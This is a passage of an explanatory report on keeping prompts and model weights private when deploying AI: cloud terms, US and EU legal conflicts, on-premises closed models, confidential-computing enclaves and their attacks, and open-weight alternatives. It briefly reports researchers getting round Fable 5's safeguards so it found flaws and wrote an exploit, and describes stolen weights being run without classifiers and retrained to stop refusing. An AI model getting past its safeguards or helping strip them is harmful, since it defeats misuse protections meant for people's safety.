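- Dedicated capacity means that no other customer's requests run on the machines. Buyers should check the wording, because cloud companies also sell "provisioned" capacity, which guarantees speed but not separate hardware.
- A private network link carries requests over the cloud company's own network and not the public internet. The customer can then block all other egress (outgoing traffic) from the systems that hold its documents.
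- Regional storage keeps saved data in a place the customer chooses, but the promise may not cover inference. Microsoft's Azure, for example, has sold "global" deployments that store data in the chosen region and may process prompts in any other.
- Customer-managed keys encrypt stored files and logs. If the customer withdraws the key, the stored copies become unreadable, which is useful when a contract ends.

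None of these measures hides a prompt from the operator while the model processes it, and only an enclave is designed to do that. Some customers keep their encryption keys on equipment outside the cloud and can refuse any request to use them, but once they approve a request, the operator's machine holds readable text.

This is good protection for a company that mainly fears outside hackers or other customers of the same cloud. It protects much less against the operator, or against a court that can give the operator orders.

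### US courts and European data

The largest cloud companies are American, so US courts can order them to produce data stored in Frankfurt or Paris. Microsoft once fought a warrant for emails stored in Ireland. Congress ended that dispute in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires providers under US jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control" wherever they store it. Investigators generally still need a judge's warrant for the content of messages. The Act creates no new duty to decrypt, so a provider without the key can hand over only encrypted data.

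Under Article 48 of the GDPR, however, a foreign court's order does not by itself justify sending personal data out of the EU, and normally must be based on an international agreement. In 2019 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, applied this to the CLOUD Act and concluded that a US warrant alone would rarely make disclosure lawful. Its June 2025 guidelines on foreign authorities' requests allow other legal grounds only in exceptional cases. A provider that receives a warrant may therefore have to choose between breaking US law and breaking European law, and the customer has no control over that choice.

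France tries to keep this conflict out of its most sensitive systems. Its SecNumCloud certificate limits how much of a cloud company non-European shareholders may own. The defence company Thales set up a French subsidiary, S3NS, to run Google's cloud technology within that limit. In June 2025 a Microsoft France executive told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he couldn't guarantee French citizens' data would never go to the US government without France's agreement, but said this had never happened.

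US prosecutors have little reason to want a German clinic's prompts, but a foreign ministry or a company under US investigation should take seriously the possibility that they will demand its data. A European provider reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because a European company that does business in the United States may also fall under US jurisdiction. The EU's own e-evidence rules also let prosecutors in one member state demand data from a provider in another.

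### Questions for a buyer

A buyer can save time by first asking where prompts might go, since the other answers don't matter if that includes a country the data isn't allowed to enter.

1. Where does inference run, and who runs it? The seller should list every region that may process a prompt, including when the usual one is full. The name on the invoice doesn't settle who operates the model. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, offers Claude through Bedrock, its own service for hosting models. It also sells access to what HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Platform on AWS* (2026) calls Anthropic's "native platform".
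2. What does the service log? On Claude Platform on AWS, Amazon's audit tool records changes to workspaces by default, and the customer can also turn on records of inference activity. Those records help to investigate misuse, but they are another log to protect. Agents usually leave more behind than single requests do. KBY Technologies' *Claude On Premises* describes a new Amazon service for Claude agents, in preview since the start of December, that stores each agent's memory and session history in Bedrock.
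3. Who may read the logs? The answer should cover support engineers, abuse reviewers and subcontractors, and whether the customer hears about it when one of them looks. For the most capable models, the developer's retention rules may require that somebody can.
4. Which terms follow the model from one cloud to another? Anthropic's agreement for patient records, for instance, doesn't cover Claude bought through Amazon or Google. The buyer should get the usage policy, the retention period and any exemption in writing for the particular cloud it will use.
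5. What happens when a court or an agency demands data? The operator can promise to notify the customer and to contest an order that conflicts with local law. But a court may forbid the notice, and the operator may lose. It is more useful to know which records the operator would have to hand over.

KBY Technologies points out that claims in an announcement are not contract terms, and would want each promise in the service terms before relying on it. A company that can't get a written answer to the third question should assume that quite a few people can read its prompts.

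### Closed weights at the customer's site

In 2025, TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* called Gemini the first proprietary frontier model that companies could run on-premises. Anthropic and OpenAI did not support this for their latest models at the time, but both have since found ways to do so. The offers differ mainly in how much control the supplier keeps.

Amazon introduced its AI Factories in *New AWS AI Factories transform customers' existing infrastructure into high-performance AI environments* (2025). They are sets of AWS equipment inside a customer's data centre. The customer supplies the space and power, and AWS installs and runs everything else. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026) reports that Claude became available at these sites on December 2, 2026, the first time customers could have it on-premises. Business Quarter's *AWS expands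 on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models are becoming available too, and that installation normally takes three to six months once the site is ready.

Prompts and answers stay in the building. Amazon says the model's developer can't see them, that neither company trains on them, and that its new Nitro v7 hardware denies access even to AWS's own operators. In *Claude on-premises*, Cornelißen (2026) looked for an independent check of that last claim and found none. According to Business Quarter, the system remains connected to an ordinary AWS region for management. That connection may be harmless, but KBY Technologies suggests asking which logs and usage measurements leave the building, and which AWS staff may enter it or reach the system remotely.

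AWS controls much of the rest of the service. Customers can use Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, but access to the stronger Fable models depends on the country. Customers get new models when AWS's ordinary regions do. Cornelißen found no public price and no statement that customers own the weights or may take them elsewhere. An AI Factory is therefore best thought of as a private cloud on the customer's premises.

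Keeping the machines on the customer's premises may still help with the CLOUD Act. If AWS really can't read the data its machines process, a US court would have trouble getting that data from AWS. Cornelißen notes that neither company's announcement addresses this. A court might decide that a company that controls the software could change it, as the FBI argued in 2016 when it wanted Apple's help unlocking an iPhone. The FBI dropped that case before an appeal could settle the question.

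It is too early to judge how well AI Factories work with Claude. *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Akbank, a Turkish bank, is already using the two together for customer support and risk management. Amazon's announcement lists Akbank only among organisations "looking to bring Claude on-premises". Amazon's description is more plausible, because the product launched on the day of the announcement and takes months to install.

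For the internet-connected version of Google Distributed Cloud (GDC), the customer is responsible for buying and maintaining the hardware, while Google manages the software, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*. The hardware must be a particular Dell server with eight Nvidia graphics cards, and a Google technician visits to install Gemini on it.

On the customer's server, Gemini runs inside confidential virtual machines, a form of enclave. Because the customer owns the machine, the enclave also helps Google keep its weights from the customer. The server must stay in constant contact with Google to prove that nobody has tampered with the software. According to Google Cloud, if the server loses contact for more than 30 minutes, the virtual machines shut down until contact returns. A hospital that bought this server to be independent of the cloud would lose access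 to its model during a long internet outage.

Prompts stay on the customer's network, but some information about the system does not. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API release notes* (2025) mention performance measurements that go to Google's monitoring service. These measurements aren't documents, but someone who saw a sudden rise in activity at a law firm the night before a takeover could still guess that a deal was close.

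Customers of this version may also have to accept an older model. In June 2026 the documentation listed only Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was about a year old. Google Cloud had announced a preview of newer Flash models for connected sites in April, but the preview required a later generation of Nvidia hardware. A customer with the original server may therefore have to buy another one to use them.

Google also offers an air-gapped version, which has to work without regular contact with the company. It became generally available in August 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, and SiliconANGLE (2025) describes logging and access controls that let customers audit their own use. A company without a suitable data centre can get either version through a reseller such as Cirrascale. The air-gapped version offers the most independence of any Google option, but every update has to be carried in.

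OpenAI's best-known on-site installation is at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. In 2025 an OpenAI representative, accompanied by armed security, brought the weights of its o3 model there in locked metal briefcases, according to a Vox article quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. The laboratory installed them on its Venado supercomputer and moved the machine to a classified network. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026) reports that the model now has access to some of the country's most sensitive data on nuclear weapons. OpenAI says Los Alamos shares Venado with two other nuclear laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia.

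Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced the system on August 28 and said it ran OpenAI's "latest" reasoning model. OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks earlier. Few customers could get even this arrangement from OpenAI, because few have the secure site, supercomputer and cleared staff that the laboratory already had. Still, the arrangement shows that a developer will let a closed model's weights leave its own machines if it trusts the customer's security.

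Smaller developers are more willing to hand over weights. Mistral, a French company, publishes the weights of some models and sells others. *Enterprise AI Goes Air-Gapped via Cloudera Mistral Deal* (Blake, 2026) reports that Mistral's full range is now available inside Cloudera, a data management product that can run on-premises or behind an air gap. Cohere, a Canadian developer, published the weights of its Command A model in 2025 for non-commercial research and required a paid licence for business use. Only a contract stops a company that has Cohere's weights from using them as it likes. A customer with this kind of licence depends on the developer for support and new versions, but doesn't need its permission each time the model starts.

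### Why developers hold back

A model's weights are a fairly portable file. GLM-5.2, the open model that Hugging Face used, takes up about 750 gigabytes, which would fit on a portable drive. Someone could send it over a one-gigabit connection in under two hours. Developers don't publish the size of their best closed models, but those would also be small enough for a thief to carry.

Once somebody has copied a model's weights, the developer can't get them back. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*, Dario Amodei has long used this argument against publishing frontier weights, since a company can withdraw a product but not a file that thousands of people have downloaded. A licensed copy at one bank is much safer than a public download, but if the bank leaks it, the developer can't recover that copy either.

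Each additional site where a model is installed gives thieves another chance to steal its weights. In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, counted 38 distinct ways to attack the security of model weights, from bribing staff to breaking into the hardware. A developer can concentrate its guards and specialists on a few data centres of its own, but not on fifty customers' sites, where the customers' employees can remove drives from the machines or attach equipment to them. Hardware that keeps the weights encrypted makes theft harder. According to *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально* (Сизов, 2026), Amazon gives Nitro v7 as one reason Anthropic allowed Claude on-premises. Amazon also says that AWS meets Anthropic's security requirements, but doesn't say what they are.

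Keeping a model's weights secure doesn't completely protect its abilities. Competitors can copy some of them through distillation, which means training their own model on the original's answers. The White House has accused Moonshot, a Chinese company, of building its open-weight Kimi K3 partly by distilling Anthropic's Fable. Distillation takes many queries and gives an imperfect copy, so developers still have good reason to guard the weights. They may also find distillation harder to detect on a customer's server, where they can't see the queries.

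The second worry is that some safeguards aren't in the weights. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists three kinds of protection against misuse in hacking: training the model to refuse, classifiers, and reviewing past use for patterns. Only the first is built into the weights. A supplier can install classifiers beside a licensed model, but somebody has to keep them running and up to date. A thief would run the model without them and could train it to stop refusing.

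A vendor can update a model's safeguards faster on its own platform than at air-gapped sites. In June 2026, after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic could deploy the classifier for every user of its own platform at once. If it had also licensed Fable to air-gapped sites, each would have remained vulnerable until someone delivered the classifier and the customer installed it.

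Developers also have a commercial reason to keep their weights private, because they can keep charging for their use. An investor quoted by The Next Web thinks Anthropic's reluctance to support open weights has more to do with competition than security. Сизов similarly argues that AI Factories put Claude into data centres where Anthropic would otherwise lose business to open models. Both motives may be at work, since the risk of theft would justify much of this caution even in a company with no competitors.

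Customers have equally good reasons to want independence. Cornelißen separates two questions that sales material tends to treat as one: whether the supplier can see the customer's data, and whether the customer can carry on if the supplier no longer wants to serve it or is no longer allowed to. A sealed model in the customer's building can protect the data well without exposing the weights. Continued use is much harder to guarantee, because a developer that can always recall its model can cut the customer off at any time.

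Suppliers such as Google could allow a break in the connection longer than 30 minutes, so that a hospital could get through a day without internet. That would also give someone who stole the server a day to attack it before it shut down. A longer limit might suit an older model, whose theft would do less damage, and a hospital could reasonably prefer an older model that keeps working. Suppliers will probably keep a way of switching off their newest models.

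### The June 2026 withdrawal

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, customers learned how quickly they can lose access to a model. The two shared an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

On June 12, the US government issued an export control order suspending foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

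The order followed the Amazon researchers' report. Their method got Fable to find several software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic tested older and weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, and found that they could do the same. Anthropic was defending its own product, but if its tests were sound, the order removed an ability that attackers could easily get elsewhere. About 100 cybersecurity leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse the order.

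The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on Anthropic's own services the next day. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft got it back soon afterwards. The model returned with a new classifier that, by Anthropic's account, flags harmless coding requests more often, and some users complained within days that the model had become worse.

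No customer was running a licensed copy of Fable on its own servers in June, so the middle rows of this table are estimates based on how such offers work.

| Arrangement | When the order arrived | Until July 1 | After the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, including private cloud | Both models stopped | Older Claude models or another provider | Fable returned with stricter filtering |
| Licensed, with a connection to the supplier | The supplier could stop the model remotely | An older installed model, if there was one | The supplier would restore and update it |
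| Licensed, behind an air gap | The model would keep running, but using it might be illegal | Support and updates might stop | Somebody would deliver the new safeguards |
| Open weights already downloaded | No effect | No effect | No effect |

The air-gapped customer has the most complicated position. In the letter lifting the controls, quoted by Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the Commerce Secretary referred to exports, re-exports, transfers within a country and "deemed" exports, which include giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. Shipping a new copy to a Turkish bank would clearly have been an export. Whether the bank could have kept using a copy it already had is less clear, but an order to suspend all access by foreign nationals would probably have covered that too. Anthropic couldn't have enforced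 the order from outside, so the bank's lawyers would have had to decide whether it applied.

An American customer with its own copy might have done better than one using a hosted model, because it knows who its employees are and could have barred only the foreign nationals. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. Customers who already have them would be better prepared for another such order, provided the supplier can restrict access customer by customer.

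The damage in June was probably small. Fable had been out for three days, so few organisations can have depended on it, and anyone who needed a strong model could go back to the one they had used the week before. A similar order against a model that a hospital had spent a year testing would do far more harm. Switching to another American company's newest model may not help, because the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

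The Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and cited the order as proof that customers can't rely on American models. Its shares rose 33%. The company had a commercial interest in saying so, but it was right about the risk of losing access, since nobody can switch off a model file on a customer's own disk.

A government can still make it illegal to use the model file. The US Treasury Secretary has suggested sanctions in response to the Kimi K3 accusation, and an American bank that ran a sanctioned company's model might have to stop using it even though it still worked. Using open-weight models from several countries would spread that risk. For most organisations, though, the cheapest protection is to keep a second model from a different supplier ready, with at least one of the two on their own hardware, and to use the second model for real work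 every few months.

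## Enclaves that hide data from the machine's operator

The operator of a private cloud can still read prompts while the model processes them. Confidential inference aims to prevent this by running the model inside an enclave. Computing on data that stays encrypted throughout is still far too slow. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) puts the overhead at up to 10,000 times.

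### From prompt to reply

If the lawyer from the earlier example used a drafting tool that ran confidential inference on current chips, her draft merger agreement would move through the system as follows.

1. The processor, made by Intel or AMD, sets up a confidential virtual machine. This works like an ordinary rented server, except that the processor encrypts its memory with keys the operator's software never holds. The NVIDIA graphics chip that runs the model starts in a confidential mode, and the two chips encrypt what they send each other.
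2. As the virtual machine starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character. Engineers call these fingerprints measurements.
3. The processor signs a report of the measurements with a key that traces back to its maker. The graphics chip signs a separate report with a key that traces back to NVIDIA. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, explain that this second report includes a random number chosen by whoever asked for it, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
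4. The lawyer's tool checks both reports, or has a verification service do it. The signatures must be genuine, the makers must not have revoked the keys, and the measurements must match a list of expected values. If any check fails, the tool refuses to connect.
5. The tool now accepts the enclave's encryption key. In the service that Cohere's *Security Model* describes, the enclave creates this key itself and Cohere never gets the secret half. If the model's weights are encrypted too, a key server makes the same checks and then releases the key that unlocks them.
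6. The tool encrypts the agreement and sends it. The enclave decrypts it in protected memory, where the model reads it and writes the list of risky clauses.
7. The enclave encrypts the list, and only the lawyer's tool can decrypt it.

The operator still learns a little. Cohere acknowledges that somebody watching the traffic can see when requests arrive, how large they are and which model they call. The operator can also turn the machine off.

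### What the client has to check

By itself, a valid signature shows only that a genuine chip has loaded software with a certain fingerprint. That software could still copy every prompt into a log. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's enclaves, likewise states that attestation proves which code the machine loaded, but not that the code is correct.

The fingerprint is useful to the customer only if the source code is available and somebody competent has read it. The customer also needs a reproducible build, which means that anyone who compiles the published source gets an identical file, byte for byte. A reviewer can then compute the fingerprint independently and compare it with the one in the report. Without a reproducible build, the customer would know that the machine runs a program with the right fingerprint, but would have to trust the provider about what that program is.

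The list of expected measurements matters just as much. If the operator supplies the list and can change it secretly, it can add an entry for software that reads prompts. The list should therefore come from a public log or an independent reviewer, and so should the program that checks measurements against it. A chat page that the provider sends to the browser on every visit is a poor place for that program, since the provider could leave out the check for one customer.

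Many customers will hand the job to a verification service. Cohere uses one that Intel runs. In June, Google Cloud made the same service available for one of its products so that customers wouldn't have to rely on Google to check Google's machines, according to *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026). That is an improvement, but a customer whose enclave runs on Intel processors then relies on Intel for both the hardware and the verification.

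Cohere says that the chip makers and cloud platforms don't publish all of their firmware, the low-level software built into the hardware. Attestation can confirm that the unpublished firmware is genuine and which version it is, but customers and other outsiders can't read its code.

An enclave can also pass every check and still let people in. Schambach and colleagues point out that many cloud services run on Kubernetes, a program for managing large numbers of machines, and that a Kubernetes administrator can use a standard command to open a session inside a confidential virtual machine and read whatever is there. In their design, only the approved application gets the decryption keys, and the operating system can't dump its memory to a file. A buyer should ask whether the measured software lets anyone log in.

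### What it costs in speed

Published figures for the slowdown range from about 1% to more than 60%, partly because the teams ran their tests differently.

Chrapek and colleagues rented a single NVIDIA H100 chip from Microsoft's Azure cloud and ran Llama 2 7B, a small and by then old open model, with vLLM, a popular program for serving models. Confidential mode reduced throughput, the amount of text processed per second, by 4% to 8%, and the loss was smaller with longer inputs and more simultaneous requests. But the H100 protects less than newer chips. It doesn't encrypt its own memory, and the fast links between several H100s are unprotected, so when a model is too big for one chip, data moving between chips has to go through the computer's main processor, which is slower.

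NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts those links. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested Blackwell on one server with eight B200 chips. They work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in finding a low overhead, but their method was good. They ran each model twice on the same machine and disks, and changed only whether the confidential features were on.

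Models running in an enclave lost about 1% to 3% of their speed with well-configured software. MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, ran about 1.5% slower on four chips and about 3% slower on eight. The loss was 30% to 40% with stock software. Qwen3-8B, a small model on a single chip, lost 34% to 39% with an unmodified copy of the serving program SGLang.

The gap comes from communication between the processor and the graphics chip, as the calculations themselves take almost no longer. Each instruction that the processor submits takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In one test, writing one more token (a word or piece of a word) for each of eight requests took about 181 instructions. Each step took 2.4 times as long as in normal mode when the processor submitted them one by one, but only 1.04 times as long when it submitted them as a single bundle. Stock software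 also makes the graphics chip wait while each new token travels back to the processor, but a patch removes most of that wait.

The table shows how many chips a service would need at each of these losses if it needs 100 without an enclave. With a 3% loss of throughput, it would need 100 ÷ 0.97, or about 103 chips.

| Test | Throughput lost | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| B200, well configured | 1–3% | 101–103 |
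| H100 on Azure | 4–8% | 104–109 |
| B200, stock software | 30–40% | 143–167 |

A buyer who skips the configuration work could therefore pay for at least 40 chips that do nothing useful.

Other tests suggest that the low figures are hard to reach in practice. For *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) rented one H100 from Google Cloud. At a fixed rate of requests, the ordinary machine produced 17.7% more text than the confidential one with a small model and 21.1% more with a larger one, so the service above would need about 118 to 121 chips. The larger model also reached its limit sooner, at around 32 simultaneous requests instead of 40. Wang and colleagues didn't trace the cause, and they advise setting aside 15% to 25% extra capacity and then measuring. Schambach and colleagues report overheads of 35% to 63% on an H200, with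 the worst result for one request at a time. They used a standard release of NVIDIA's serving software, so their tests may have had the same avoidable delays as the stock B200 tests.

NVIDIA's own figure is a loss of 2%, according to *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*. That looks achievable for a large provider with engineers who tune its software full-time. A hospital that rents one chip and installs the default package should expect a larger loss. The loss also depends on the kind of work. Even in the well-configured B200 tests, it rose to about 14% when the model wrote short answers of 256 tokens, and it was 10% to 13% for training a model. None of these losses is large enough to rule out enclaves for a hospital or law firm with a real need for secrecy.

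### Attacks on the hardware

Asad and Grunseid assumed the enclave was secure and measured only its overhead. Since autumn 2025, several teams have shown that someone who can physically open the server can break the enclave's security.

The best-known of these attacks is *TEE.fail*, by researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix. The attacker fits a small device between a memory module and its slot, then monitors the encrypted data passing through. The parts are ordinary electronics that cost under $1,000. The attacker also has to control the server's operating system. The attack takes three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

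The attack works because current Intel and AMD server chips encrypt the same data at the same memory address the same way each time. An observer can therefore spot repeated values and gradually work out secrets from the pattern. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that an older Intel design for consumer computers resisted this kind of attack by varying the encryption on every write. Fixing the server chips requires changing the encryption hardware inside the processor, which a software update cannot do.

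TEE.fail affects the latest enclaves from both companies. SecurityWeek reports that two attacks published a few weeks earlier, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on servers with the previous generation of memory. TEE.fail also defeats NVIDIA's protection, because its graphics chips depend on the processor's enclave. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers' finding that they could take signing keys from fully updated machines and use them to run AI work with no enclave while still passing the client's check.

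A stolen signing key is worse than a break-in at one server because it can make an unprotected machine elsewhere look like a genuine enclave. An attacker could buy a server and extract its key, but would still have to get the victim's prompts sent to the fake machine. That is hard for an outsider but fairly easy for the cloud company, which decides where requests go.

Intel and AMD published advisories, but neither plans to issue mitigations, according to SC Media. Both exclude attacks by someone with physical access to the machine from what their products are meant to stop, although AMD has begun to narrow this exception, according to *AMD SEV-SNP*. The exclusion is reasonable when the server is in a guarded building. But the guards work for the operator, and people buy enclaves so that they don't have to trust the operator.

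*Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, published in May 2026, describes an attack that needs no device in the memory slot. It uses only software to extract a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, which went on sale in 2021. The chip derives its signing keys from this secret, so a thief could use it to make an unsafe machine pass as safe. Customers can refuse to connect to Milan processors if the client checks the chip's model as well as its software. Researchers also keep finding side channels, which reveal secrets through signals such as timing or power use. Cohere lists them among the risks that its design doesn't fully remove.

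### A curious employee and a state

Suppose a support engineer at the provider hears about the merger and wants to read the agreement. In a well-built enclave he cannot log in, and if he changes the software, its fingerprint changes and the lawyer's tool will not connect. He could try to install a device in the server, but he would first have to find out which of thousands of machines will handle her request. He would also need control of the operating system and unsupervised access to the rack.

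Google makes this harder still by sending requests for its own system through relays run by other companies and replacing the user's identity with an anonymous token, so that an insider can't pick out one person's traffic. This protects users much better than a promise that staff won't look. For most hospitals and law firms, a curious or bribed employee is also the more realistic worry.

A state with access to the data centre is harder to defend against. It can order the operator to let its engineers in, and it can easily afford to spend $1,000. It can also pressure the chip maker. InfoQ (2025) quotes an online commenter's warning that the maker holds the keys and could share access if compelled. A government could also order a provider to install altered software, though the provider would have trouble doing so secretly if every release had to appear in a public log.

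Enclaves make it harder for a state to read a user's prompts. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a LessWrong post, argues that nobody can obtain a user's queries from such a system by subpoena. This is right for an ordinary demand for old records, if the enclave discards each prompt, but a government that prepares in advance could still capture prompts by attacking a running machine. A foreign ministry that fears the country where the servers stand should not put its prompts there, even in an enclave.

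### Who the deployed systems keep out

Apple has gone furthest in letting outsiders check its work. Its Private Cloud Compute has handled requests from Apple's devices since 2024, at first only on Apple's own chips. In 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that some of the work would move to Google's data centres, on Intel processors and NVIDIA graphics chips. Apple publishes every program that runs there, and its devices accept only software that Apple has approved. It also records the hardware in a public-style ledger whose entries can't be removed, so a server that somebody bought and tampered with at home shouldn't be able to join.

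Apple requires proof from at least two chips by different makers for the parts most useful to a data thief, so one stolen Intel key shouldn't be enough. This is the best defense so far against attacks like TEE.fail, although one of the chips is Titan, made by Google, which also runs the data center.

Google's Private AI Compute, which serves features on its Pixel phones, aims to hide user data from everyone but the user, even Google. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says that administrators can't access user data even in an emergency. The ordinary servers use AMD's enclaves. The Gemini models run on Google's own AI chips, in what the company calls a hardened platform with protection comparable to an enclave. Outsiders have less evidence to check than they do with Apple's system. Google publishes fingerprints of the programs, but the servers send proof of their integrity to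 an internal Google service, and in November 2025 the company still listed outside inspection of that proof as a future step. The security firm NCC Group has reviewed the design and parts of the cryptography.

Anthropic has published research but no product. Its *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* sketches a small "loader" that decrypts prompts and passes them to the AI chip, while the rest of the serving software handles only encrypted data. The loader runs only programs that several engineers have reviewed. A key server controls which machines receive the decryption keys, so customers still have to trust Anthropic if it runs that server. The company is exploring versions in which other parties run it. Anthropic says it will rely on its cloud suppliers for physical security for now, so the design doesn't yet protect data from them.

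| System | Meant to keep out | What outsiders can check | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Apple and, for the newer part, Google | Published programs, test access for researchers | Owners of Apple devices |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Google | Published fingerprints, one outside review | Users of some Pixel features |
| Anthropic's research design | Most of Anthropic's own systems | A published description | Nobody yet |
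| Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted | Cohere and the cloud company | Signed reports, reproducible builds | Cohere's business customers |
| OpenAI's Private Inference | OpenAI | Signed reports | A small test group |

In early December 2026, no leading closed model was generally available to businesses through a hosted service of this kind. OpenAI is the closest, having begun testing Private Inference with a few customers on November 25, but it has not announced a price. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that the company first showed the feature in September.

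Cohere does sell such a service, but its models are not among the strongest. In September, Kerner (2026) reported in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that the company planned to publish all of its serving software so that auditors could confirm it doesn't log or leak data. Cohere's documentation already describes much of this code as open source. Before relying on the code, a buyer should check that it has been published and that it produces the expected fingerprint.

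Someone who needs an enclave today can also rent one and run an open-weight model in it. Google Cloud offers confidential machines with H100 chips, and in June it added a preview of machines with the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell chip. Google has published free software that encrypts prompts on the customer's computer and decrypts them only inside a server that has passed the check.

### Weights hidden from the customer

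The same hardware can protect a developer from its customer, as it does when Google installs Gemini on a customer's server. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists a similar arrangement between Dell and SpaceXAI.

NVIDIA has published a design for this. The developer sends the encrypted model to the customer's site. When the machine starts, it must prove to a key server that its chips are genuine and that it is running the approved software before the server releases the key to the weights. The model runs inside the enclave, where the customer can't copy the weights and the developer can't see the questions or answers. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* stresses that the attestation has to be mutual, because the customer also needs proof of what the enclave will do with its data.

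That proof is hard to get because, in NVIDIA's design, the developer controls the software inside the enclave as well as the weights, and may keep the source code secret. The customer then gets a fingerprint of a program it can't read. Developers could solve much of this by publishing the serving software and encrypting only the weights, or by letting an auditor trusted by both sides inspect the code. Until they do, the customer's best protection is its own firewall. The customer controls the network around the machine, so it can block every outgoing connection except the one to the key server. NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* also requires that logs contain no prompts, answers or keys, and the customer can check at least the logs that leave the enclave.

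The developer has a bigger problem, because the customer owns the server and, if dishonest, could work on it undisturbed for months. In a cloud data centre, the person who wants the secret usually can't get to the memory slots. The reward would also be larger, since a customer who broke the enclave could get the weights of a model that cost a fortune to train, while a bribed data-centre technician might get one law firm's prompts. After TEE.fail, a developer would be unwise to send its newest model to a customer it wouldn't trust with an unencrypted copy. Tamper-resistant cases and regular inspections might help. An enclave also doesn't prevent distillation.

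Faults are difficult for both sides because the enclave also hides the data needed to diagnose them. When Asad and Grunseid tried to trace the delays, they found that NVIDIA disables its detailed performance-tracing tools in confidential mode because the tools could leak protected data. An engineer can't look inside the enclave to find out why the model gives a hospital strange answers. The developer also can't see misuse unless it builds some form of detection into the enclave.

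Security updates can also stop the model. When a chip maker repairs its firmware, the measurements change, and the key server does not release the key until the developer has approved the new values. If the developer approves them late, the hospital must either run firmware with a known flaw or go without the model until then.

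## Running open weights on one's own hardware

An organisation that downloads open weights can keep its model running without anyone's approval. But it gets a somewhat weaker model and takes over work that a provider would otherwise do, such as buying the machines, patching the software and securing the logs. Two university hospitals, in Sapporo and Bonn, have published detailed accounts of how they did this.

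### The lag behind closed models

In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was about as good as the best closed models had been three months earlier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models from different years on a single index and finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached each open model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

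This lag grows each day until somebody publishes better weights. Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights came out on November 4. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months on its own index between January and May, so Raschka's figure isn't unusual.

The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of Epoch AI's index that concentrates on security tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 scored 160 in October, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171. They warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests. The comparison also predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, which may have narrowed the gap a little. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude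 Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, finds that model comparable to a closed one released about five months before Kimi's weights.

An average like this can misstate what a particular user loses, because the lag depends on the task. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2, an earlier open model, four months behind on short security exercises and almost seven months behind on long simulated attacks, though the institute had fewer long tests. Raschka puts Kimi K3 only 95 days behind at its launch, but The Decoder reports that it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at writing exploits.

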